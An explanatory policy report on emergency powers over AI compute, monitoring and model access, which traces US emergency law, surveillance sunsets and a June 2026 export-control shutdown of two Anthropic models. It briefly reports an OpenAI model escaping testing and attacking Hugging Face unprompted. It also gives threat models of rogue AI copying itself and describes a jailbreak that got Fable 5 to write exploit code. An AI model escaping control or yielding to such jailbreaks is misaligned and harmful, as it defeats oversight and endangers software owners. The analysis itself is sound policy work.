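# Emergency powers over AI compute, monitoring and model access: do they reduce safety by concentrating power?

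## What emergency powers over AI are, and how they could help or harm safety

An emergency power is authority to act faster, more widely or with less procedure than ordinary law allows, on the ground that a danger is urgent. About 90 percent of the world's constitutions provide for a state of emergency, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024), and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014. A declaration usually moves power from parliament and the courts to the executive and suspends some individual rights. The government is expected to return the power after dealing with the emergency, such as a war or flood.

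Governments have begun to use or seek such powers over artificial intelligence. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that a US Commerce Department order to Anthropic, a leading AI company, in effect took its two newest models off the market worldwide in June 2026. The department relied on export control law, which requires government permission to transfer goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. By contrast, when Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate on 2 December 2026, no official gained any authority, as the Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* concedes while attacking the phrase.

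Emergency power also differs from licensing, which forbids an activity until an authority permits it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes the two by timing: emergency statutes might restrict a dangerous system in a true emergency, while an approval regime would try to prevent the emergency far in advance. In practice, emergency power can turn into licensing. Anton Leicht argues in *Locked Down*, a 2026 essay on the US government's growing hold over AI, that after the June order no sane developer will simply release a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time). If he is right, a power that officials used once now works as an unwritten licensing rule.

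Whether such powers make people safer depends partly on what counts as safety. If it means fewer and smaller disasters, whoever causes them, then a government turning AI against its own citizens is a safety failure, as is an AI system escaping its operators' control. The worry about emergency powers is that they concentrate power in so few people that others can no longer refuse, correct or remove them. Checks normally prevent this. A check is any person or body able to block, review or reverse a decision, such as a court, a legislature, a rival company or a newspaper.

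### Compute, monitoring and access

Compute means the specialised chips, and the data centres full of them, that companies use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and whoever holds the finished weights can run the model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why chips appeal to officials who want to control AI. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and weights are easy to copy. A large cluster of chips draws so much electricity that it is hard to hide, sellers can refuse to deliver chips, regulators can measure computing power, and very few firms can make the best chips. Officials with power over compute can decide who gets chips and how many or, if the hardware has a built-in switch, whether the chips keep working.

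Monitoring collects information about the developers who train models and the people who use them. For example, a government might require cloud companies to report which customers rent large amounts of compute, or inspect a model before its release. This looks milder because it only collects information, but whoever holds that information can use it to identify whom to stop. Sastry and colleagues also warn that central stores of data about who computes what would attract attackers.

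Power over access is the power to decide who may use a finished model, and its effect depends on how the developer distributes that model. A hosted model runs on servers the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can refuse a request, ban a user or switch the model off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and its developer cannot take them back. Hosted models have safeguards such as classifiers, which screen requests for dangerous content. Users sometimes get past these safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to do what the safeguards should prevent. The developer can patch a hosted model once it learns of a jailbreak, but Leicht points out that anyone can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model. An order to withdraw a model can therefore work quickly if the model is hosted, but it achieves almost nothing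 if the weights are already public. This pushes governments to act earlier, by controlling the chips or forbidding the release.

### The case for such powers

The most familiar argument for emergency powers is that they let governments act quickly. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) considers events on the scale of the worst natural disasters, with damage of billions of dollars or more, and describes two ways AI could cause one. A model could give malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or developers could lose control of a system that then gathers resources and copies itself. Either could happen before a legislature had time to pass a bill. A mild version of the second happened in 2026, when an internal OpenAI model broke out of testing and, without instruction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

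*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, a shutdown would realistically require going to court. California and New York are the only US jurisdictions that impose enforceable duties on frontier developers, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, and their statutes require disclosure but do not let regulators halt a model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* also finds that current proposals for new powers focus on who should decide to stop a system and give little detail on how to stop it, when officials may not know where the system is running and on-site generators may keep the data centre going.

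One actor can also impose a risk on everybody. A company that publishes the weights of a model useful to weapon-makers decides for the whole world, cannot reverse the decision, and bears only a small part of any resulting harm. Its competitors cannot veto the release. This is the usual reason for regulating dangerous industries, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has extended this reasoning to a conditional case for global surveillance.

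Control is feasible as well as desirable because there are so few parties to control. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83 percent by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI compute. An authority that could direct those five companies could direct most of the hardware used for frontier AI. But Sastry and colleagues note that developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so control over chips can slow the development of the newest models but cannot keep last year's abilities scarce for long.

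### How concentration can cost safety

None of this shows that concentrated control is dangerous in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentration nor wide diffusion as automatically safe. It says that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration should explain how influence turns harmful and why the available corrections fail, and there are at least five such explanations.

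The most obvious risk is that the holder misuses the power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that oppressive officials could misuse tools such as chip registers. A register shows who has the means to train a model, and the authority that keeps it can deny chips to a critic. AI may also remove an old obstacle to tyranny, the need for cooperative subordinates, because officials who have been replaced by software cannot refuse orders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes automated administration pushing human discretion out of government.

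Even an honest holder of emergency powers can do damage by misjudging a risk. Rivals and outside researchers may notice one developer's mistake and act differently, but a single authority's mistake binds everyone, and nobody can point it out if the reasoning is secret. A remote off switch has a similar weakness because it gives attackers a single system to seize. Sastry and colleagues note that those attackers could include a misaligned AI, meaning one pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

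Governments could also use the danger from AI as a pretext for other aims. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that hardware controls adopted for safety could be used to monitor legitimate research, hold back commercial competitors or deny computing power for political reasons. Large AI companies could benefit too, because they have a strong incentive to support rules that only they can meet. Political scientists call a regulator captured when it comes to serve the firms it should restrain.

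Access restrictions mainly bind the people who obey them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes governments that want early access to a model from independent evaluators who test it and cybersecurity researchers who use it for defense. A blanket order aimed at attackers can also cut off evaluators and defenders, while attackers switch to a stolen copy or a foreign model. Secrecy can also shut out independent evaluators, though less visibly. After the Hugging Face attack, two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, took on the investigation of what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Leicht fears that as more information becomes classified, intelligence agencies will argue that only they can do such work.

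Finally, the power may outlast the danger. In Leicht's account, officials overreach, opponents force them to retreat about halfway, and some of the new power usually remains. AI can make that power harder to remove, because a government that controls the best models can use them to monitor chips and slower rivals, and so keep its control. This persistence makes misuse, mistakes and pretexts serious, because a society can recover from them if the power behind them lapses.

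People who favour strong controls have a good reply, which is that doing nothing also concentrates power. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that an unregulated race ends by default with one company winning, after which its government merges with it, seizes it or loses to it. The post compares chip rules to the registration and inspection that American factories making Xanax already undergo. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by thedavidsj, rejects such comparisons. Its author, who claims a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, notes that regulators can police uranium without watching anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips, by contrast, are themselves the general-purpose tool, and the author spent months looking for a way to block the dangerous uses without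 intruding on the rest, but found none.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The sceptical paper accepts some export controls and checks on chip buyers, and the enthusiastic one acknowledges that a government could enact the parts of a plan that concentrate power without the parts that spread it. Much of their disagreement is about whether an authority needs to know only where the chips are or also what they are computing.

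### A worked example

The benefit and risk of an emergency power can be compared as expected harm per year. Let p be the chance of an AI emergency in a given year, H the harm it would do, and e the share of that harm the power would avert. The power then averts p × e × H of harm a year on average. If a is the yearly chance that the holder abuses the power and A is the harm the abuse does, the power also causes a × A of harm a year on average.

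These numbers are invented. If p is 1 percent, H is 1,000 units of harm and e is one half, the power avoids 5 units of harm a year. If a is 2 percent and A is 100 units, it also causes 2 units a year. With these numbers the power is worth having, because it avoids 3 more units of harm a year than it causes.

That result assumes that somebody stops each abuse and repairs the damage. If an abuser can instead use the power to stay in place permanently, the 100 units recur every year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats this as a real possibility, with AI making "infinitely stable dictatorships". At a 2 percent chance of abuse each year, the chance that the holder has entrenched itself is about 18 percent after 10 years (1 − 0.98^10) and about 45 percent after 30.

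| Years counted | Chance of an entrenched holder | Harm avoided | Cost if others correct each abuse | Cost if the abuser stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 18% | 50 | 20 | 104 |
| 30 | 45% | 150 | 60 | 773 |

If the yearly risk stays the same, an emergency power that is worth having for about four years does far more harm than good over thirty. An expiry date helps only if someone can still enforce it when it comes.

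The five routes affect different terms in the sum. Misuse and pretext raise a. Uncorrected mistakes and shut-out defenders lower e and could make it negative, meaning the power would make an emergency worse. If a power outlasts the danger it was meant for, a × A remains after p has fallen.

Proponents of a halt to frontier AI base their case on the fact that human extinction is permanent too. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent without the power, it accumulates to 26 percent over 30 years, compared with 14 percent with the power. On these numbers, the power lowers the risk of extinction by about 12 percentage points but raises the risk of another irreversible disaster by up to 45. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the yearly risk of extinction is far higher, so the same formula would lead them to the opposite conclusion. thedavidsj thinks permanent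 authoritarian rule could be worse than having no future at all.

Two quantities in the sum are easier to influence than those. The first is the baseline, because *a* should count only the abuse that the power adds to what would happen anyway. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad lock-in, meaning harmful conditions that can no longer be undone, as moderate both for an internationally agreed halt and for today's light regulation. They rate it high for a national project in which the United States races for sole control. Their ratings suggest that who holds the power matters more than whether it exists. The second quantity is *a* itself. If good checks cut it from 2 percent to 0.2 percent a year, the chance of entrenchment over 30 years would drop from 45 percent to about 6 percent. Nobody has measured *a* for AI, and the nearest evidence comes from ordinary states of emergency.

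### Five questions for any emergency power

Much depends on the checks, so it is useful to know how each power is designed. Bjørnskov and Voigt list six matters that every emergency constitution must settle, from the conditions for declaring an emergency to the body that monitors legality. For AI, these reduce to five questions.

- Who holds the power, both to declare the emergency and to act on it?
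- What triggers it, and does anyone outside have to confirm the facts?
- What does it reach: one model, one company, all large data centres?
- When does it end, and does ending it take a decision or only the passing of time?
- Who can review it, and soon enough to matter?

A proposal that the California government published on 16 November 2026 shows how emergency powers over AI could work. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a model to halt at once on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The developer could challenge the order in court and seek a temporary injunction, but would have to comply in the meantime. The power is therefore narrow, hard to trigger and subject to court review,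 but the rules for ending an order are looser. Officials would rescind it once the imminent danger had passed, and unless a court intervened, the same officials who issued the order would apparently decide when that was. The proposal is a recommendation that the legislature would have to approve.

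## What earlier states of emergency and temporary surveillance laws did to checks on power

In the United States, national emergencies have stayed in force because the government forgot to end them. In 1973 a Senate special committee looked for emergencies still in force and found four. The oldest was President Franklin Roosevelt's, declared over the bank failures of 1933. President Truman had declared one of the others and President Nixon two, according to Becky Little at History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set the procedure that presidents still follow.

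### How an American emergency begins and continues

The Act requires a president to publish the declaration and name the statutes he means to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. But the Act does not list the powers a declaration brings, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out. Those powers come from more than a hundred provisions in other laws, on subjects ranging from foreign trade to dumping garbage at sea. Declaring an emergency therefore lets a president use powers that Congress sometimes granted decades earlier, with other dangers in mind.

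No U.S. law defines an emergency, and a president needs nobody's approval to declare one, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. Renewing one takes only a notice in the Federal Register. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, a resolution by Congress to end an emergency has taken effect only if the president signs it or two thirds of each house override his veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the override failed. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before President Biden planned to end it.

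The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between November 1979 and January 2026, and The Preamble counts 48 still in force. President Carter declared the oldest of these during the Iran hostage crisis, and President Trump renewed it in November 2025. Some emergencies ended when the reason for them went away, such as the one over apartheid South Africa (1985 to 1991). But the automatic expiry of emergencies that aren't renewed seems to have had little effect. One of the Iran emergencies lapsed for two months in 2018, apparently because the previous renewal had gone out two months early and nobody adjusted the calendar. Another emergency, over uranium from Russian warheads, expired in 2013, a year after President Obama had declared a new one that protected the same property.

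The entries on export controls matter most for AI. Each time the export control statute lapsed, in 1983, 1984, 1990, 1994 and 2001, the president declared an emergency to keep the regulations in force. The 2001 emergency remains in effect, and its latest listed renewal was in August 2025, although Congress gave the regulations a permanent statute in 2018. The Commerce Department used these regulations against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

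### IEEPA and the tariff ruling

Presidents make most declarations to use a single statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal survey from the Institute for Law & AI, it is the sole or main statute in 65 of 71 emergencies. IEEPA lets a president investigate, block or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes at least in substantial part from abroad.

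For 48 years no president used IEEPA to impose tariffs. In February 2025 President Trump did so against Canada, Mexico and China, citing illicit drugs, and in April he extended tariffs to nearly all trading partners, citing the trade deficit. Importers sued, and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that IEEPA allows a president to "regulate" imports, but the government could not point to any federal statute in which the power to regulate includes the power to tax. The Court also reasoned that the eight verbs listed with "regulate", such as "block" and "prohibit", have nothing to do with raising revenue.

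A court did check this emergency power, but it took more than a year. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs but paused their rulings during the appeal, so the government kept collecting. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* puts the amount collected at over $130 billion and adds that the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another trade law within hours. That law limits such tariffs to 15 percent, and to 150 days unless Congress extends them, so the ruling did push the president into a narrower power. It did not end the trade-deficit emergency itself, which President Trump renewed on 24 March 2026, a month after losing the case.

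A shutdown order against an AI model might do all its good or harm within weeks, so delay would matter more there. The tariff case also supports a warning from Justice Robert Jackson, quoted in *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026). When the Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, Jackson wrote that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". The United States had run trade deficits for decades before a president who wanted emergency powers declared them an emergency.

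### Section 215 and its sunset dates

Congress must act to end a power under the National Emergencies Act, but a power with a sunset clause expires unless Congress renews it. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is probably the best-documented test of a sunset clause.

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act changed the rules for secret orders for business records, which the government obtains from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. That court usually hears only the government's side. Before 2001 the government could demand records from only four kinds of business, such as vehicle rental firms, and had to give the court specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) explains that section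 215 extended the orders to "any tangible things" and required the government only to state that it wanted them for a foreign intelligence, terrorism or espionage investigation. Congress set the change to expire at the end of 2005.

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended it by about five weeks |
| 3 February 2006 | Renewed it to the end of 2009 and required the government to show that records were relevant |
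| 31 December 2009 | Extended it by two months |
| 28 February 2010 | Extended it by a year |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended it by three months |
| 27 May 2011 | Extended it by four years |
| 1 June 2015 | Let it lapse for a day, then renewed it to December 2019 with new limits |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended it by three months |
| 15 March 2020 | Let it lapse |

The public did not know what Congress was renewing on the first six of those dates. From 2006 the National Security Agency used section 215 to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long. The court had secretly accepted that the whole collection was "relevant" to terrorism investigations. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the collection from classified briefings, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government read the law, but secrecy rules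 kept him from explaining why. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, gave the documents to journalists. The next renewal, the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, ended the bulk collection.

So the sunset clause forced votes for ten years but did little to check the power until members of Congress and voters knew what it did. Snowden's leak also let outsiders ask whether the programme had made anyone safer. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it could not identify any threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The share of harm averted, *e* in the worked sum, was therefore close to zero, and for seven years nobody outside a small group could have found that out.

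The provision's lapse in 2020 did not come from a judgement that the danger had passed either. The day after it lapsed, the Senate passed a 77-day extension, which FPRI's *The FBI’s FISA Process Is Broken* (2020) lists among the many matters that the pandemic pushed down the agenda. In May the Senate passed a longer renewal with some reforms and sent it back to the House (Klitenic and Serafino, *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27*, 2020). President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, threatened a veto, and the House dropped the vote. A grandfather clause still keeps the power available for investigations that began before the expiry date and for offences committed before it.

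### Section 702 in late 2026

A similar clause now governs a larger programme under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress added the section in 2008 to let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone, email and cloud companies. Officials write a yearly certification of their procedures, and once the surveillance court approves it, companies must comply without a separate court order for each target. The collection also includes messages between those foreigners and Americans, which the FBI and other agencies can search without a warrant. The oversight board judged this programme valuable in 2014, unlike the phone records programme.

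Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The House had voted 235 to 191 in April to renew it until 2029, but a Senate motion to take up the bill failed 47 to 52 on 5 June. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the collapse in Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. The sunset date let legislators reconsider the power when they distrusted the people about to hold it, a chance they don't get when the president renews a state of emergency each year.

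Yet the collection continues, because the transition rules keep any existing order in effect until it expires. The court had approved a new one-year certification in March, so the agencies can carry on until 17 March 2027. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The March order was still secret in late June, although the two senior senators on the intelligence committee had asked for its release. Six days before the expiry, two Republican committee chairs sent a letter urging the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes that letter and the route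 Congress left in place, an individual court order for each target on a showing of probable cause.

Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director have asked Congress to renew Section 702 before January, when Democrats take control and would probably require warrants for searches about Americans. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wants to attach the renewal to a larger bill. Reform groups object that putting it in the annual defense bill would deny members a separate vote on the warrant question. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

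Agencies also increasingly use a temporary counterterrorism power against drug trafficking and for cybersecurity, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026).

### What the cross-country studies measure

American cases can show how a power ends or fails to end, but the larger fear is that emergencies damage democracy itself. Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney estimated in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than otherwise. If the ordinary chance of decline were 2 percent a year (an invented number), a 75 percent increase would raise it to 3.5 percent. Over ten years of unbroken emergency, the chance of decline would be about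 30 percent instead of 18.

Not all of that difference can be attributed to the declaration. A leader who already means to weaken the opposition has a reason to declare an emergency, in which case the decline causes the emergency. A war, an insurgency or an attempted coup might also damage democratic institutions even without a declaration. These causes are hard to separate in Turkey, where the government was already putting pressure on judges and journalists before soldiers attempted a coup in July 2016. During the two-year emergency that followed, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree and held the referendum that replaced the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. Its ambition predated the emergency, but the emergency helped it remove people who could have resisted. Statistical controls for conflict and past democracy reduce this problem but don't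 eliminate it, because no control variable measures a leader's intentions.

Natural disasters offer a cleaner test, because no government causes an earthquake in order to gain power. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt used them to test whether constitutions that give the executive more advantages in an emergency save more lives. For disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages, and the difference was larger where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to expand their power. Another possibility is that badly run states both write generous emergency clauses and build weak houses. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that stronger emergency powers lead to a better response.

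Covid-19 then put most of the world under emergency rules at once. Researchers at the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which scores countries on democracy each year, tracked seven kinds of violation of democratic standards in 144 countries through 2020, including emergency measures with no time limit and restrictions on the legislature and the media. *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), by Amanda Edgell, Jean Lachapelle and colleagues, reports that countries with more violations did not have lower death rates. Under-reporting by authoritarian governments would have made the violators' death rates look lower than they were, so the absence of any advantage is fairly telling.

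The institute's 2021 democracy report, however, concluded that the pandemic's direct effect on the overall level of democracy in 2020 had been limited. It counted major violations in 9 democracies and moderate ones in 23, compared with 55 autocracies that had either major or moderate violations. Most democracies went through the pandemic without major violations. Lührmann and Rooney's average therefore hides wide variation, and the condition of the courts and the press before an emergency probably matters a great deal.

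### The limits American states adopted after Covid-19

Legislatures, courts and voters in several American states took back emergency power during the pandemic, and the Cato Institute gives four examples. In October 2020 Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. In May 2021 Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The limit had been 90 days, and the governor could renew a declaration alone. Kentucky's legislature limited many emergency orders to 30 days. Ohio's legislature capped states of emergency at 90 days unless extended and gave itself the power to end one after 30 days.

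These are real reductions in executive power, made soon after a crisis. Cato complains that they came late and were needlessly partisan. The complaint about partisanship fits Kentucky, where a Republican legislature overrode a Democratic governor's veto, better than Ohio, where both sides were Republican. The Michigan case also followed the pattern of the tariff ruling. Within days of losing the 1945 law, the governor's administration reissued many of the same restrictions through the state health department under a different statute. Limiting one emergency law constrains a government only to the extent that other laws don't grant the same power.

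### Does power ratchet upward?

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, makes the classic argument that governments keep some of the power they gain in a crisis. Higgs studied the growth of the American federal government through two world wars and the Depression. He argued that it expanded sharply in each crisis and then shrank, but never to where it would have been without the crisis. In his account, some of the growth lasted because statutes and agencies stayed in place, and the rest because citizens who had lived under controls came to regard them as normal. Roosevelt, for example, relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a law from the First World War, to close the banks in 1933. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) descends from the same law.

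Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two law professors who favour judicial deference to the executive in emergencies, replied in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that nobody has shown that each emergency leaves civil liberties permanently weaker. Americans enjoyed more freedom of speech after the twentieth century's wars than before them. Posner and Vermeule also question why officials and voters who can expand a power during a crisis could not reduce it later. Some measures may also survive because governments learn that they are useful.

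Emergency powers that end unless legislators vote to renew them have tended to shrink or lapse, at least once the public knew about them, as with section 215 and Pennsylvania's declarations. Powers that a president can extend by signature have tended to stay, as with the 1979 Iran emergency and the export control emergency of 2001. It also matters whom a power affects. Curfews annoy everyone, so politicians compete to lift them, whereas sanctions and export licences affect a few firms and foreigners who cannot vote. Controls on AI chips and models look more like sanctions and export licences, so Higgs's account is the better guide to them. Posner and Vermeule's point about learning still stands, though, because a power's survival does not prove that it was bad.

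### The laws already available for use on AI

Officials who wanted to control AI could already use existing law. The Institute for Law & AI searched US law for powers that could track or license the hardware, training or release of frontier models, and ranked them by likely usefulness. Its 2024 estimates for the most relevant powers are below.

| Existing law | What it could do to AI | Estimated likelihood of use |
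|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make developers report on training and safety tests | Already in use; reasonably likely again |
| Export Administration Regulations | Require a licence to send chips, software or data abroad | Already in use for chips; new uses likely |
| IEEPA | Block foreign transactions or attach conditions to them | Already in use for checks on cloud customers |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or seize radio-emitting devices, arguably including data centres | Unlikely; no president has used it |
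| Conditions on federal funding | Require safety practices from contractors | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Pursue unfair or deceptive practices and demand information | Unlikely for licensing, somewhat likely for tracking |
| Review of foreign investment | Block foreign purchases of AI and chip companies | Unlikely to control models directly |

Further down, the institute listed the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and the statutes on biological and chemical weapons. It did not recommend governing through this mix of laws, and concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. It expected the most aggressive uses to stay rare because recent administrations had been reluctant to stretch their powers. That expectation relied on presidents keeping to past habits, and the 2025 tariffs showed that a president could quickly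 abandon a habit of 48 years.

IEEPA had already been applied to AI in a limited way. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used that emergency as the basis for requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers who might train powerful models, so he did not need to declare a new one for AI.

The tariff ruling leaves room for such uses. The Court took away the power to tax under IEEPA, but its reasoning treated blocking and prohibiting transactions as the Act's purpose, and a government would want to block a dangerous model. A whole licensing system for AI built on the Act would be harder to defend in court, because under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a power of vast economic or political significance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark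 and Scher, 2025) argues that the doctrine means Congress must pass a new law before an agency can require approval for AI models. But only three of the six justices in the tariff majority relied on it, so the ruling leaves open how far the doctrine would restrain an emergency order about AI.

Export controls generally do not cover software that its maker has published without restriction, so they exempt most open-weight models. The exemption does not extend to hosted models, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on their developers by letter, with immediate effect.

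## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter, and within hours the company cut off all customers' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

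### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that block even many harmless cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, which lets selected partners use Anthropic's strongest models to defend software.

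Press reports often confuse Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic kept from the public for fear of misuse. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* explains how the models are related. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which broke the news of the order, reported an official's claim that another company had jailbroken "Mythos", but that company had got past the safeguards of Fable 5. The order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, not Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that its other models stayed available.

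The company was Amazon, whose researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Such requests are hard to police because a programmer securing her own software and an attacker studying someone else's would type much the same words.

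Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Nairametrics' *Amazon CEO's complaint triggered block on Anthropic AI models* (2026). Officials met at the White House, security researchers began testing the claim, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or take the model offline. Amazon has not confirmed the conversation. It told Reuters that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that it does not share the details (The Standard, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says*).

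Each side describes the talks before the letter differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic thought the jailbreak too minor to justify withdrawing its main product, while officials thought it serious and saw the refusal as obstruction.

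President Trump approved the order, although some people in the White House worried about its effect on innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. He barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

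Officials also gave conflicting accounts of what would end the order. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Sacks wrote the next day that he hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem, after which Fable 5 could return to general release. A patch from Anthropic would not harden government networks, so the company could have met Sacks's condition without meeting the other official's.

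Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Lutnick sends the letter and Anthropic cuts off all users | 0 |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 | 14 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the export controls | 18 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide | 19 |

The legal restriction lasted 18 days and the public outage lasted 19. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) rounds these figures down to two weeks.

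### How an order about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick's authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers items with both military and civilian uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. To control something new, the bureau can publish a rule and invite comments, which takes time. It can avoid the delay by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export.

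The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers that might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concern particular buyers, and the department often follows them with a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic applied to foreigners of every nationality, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

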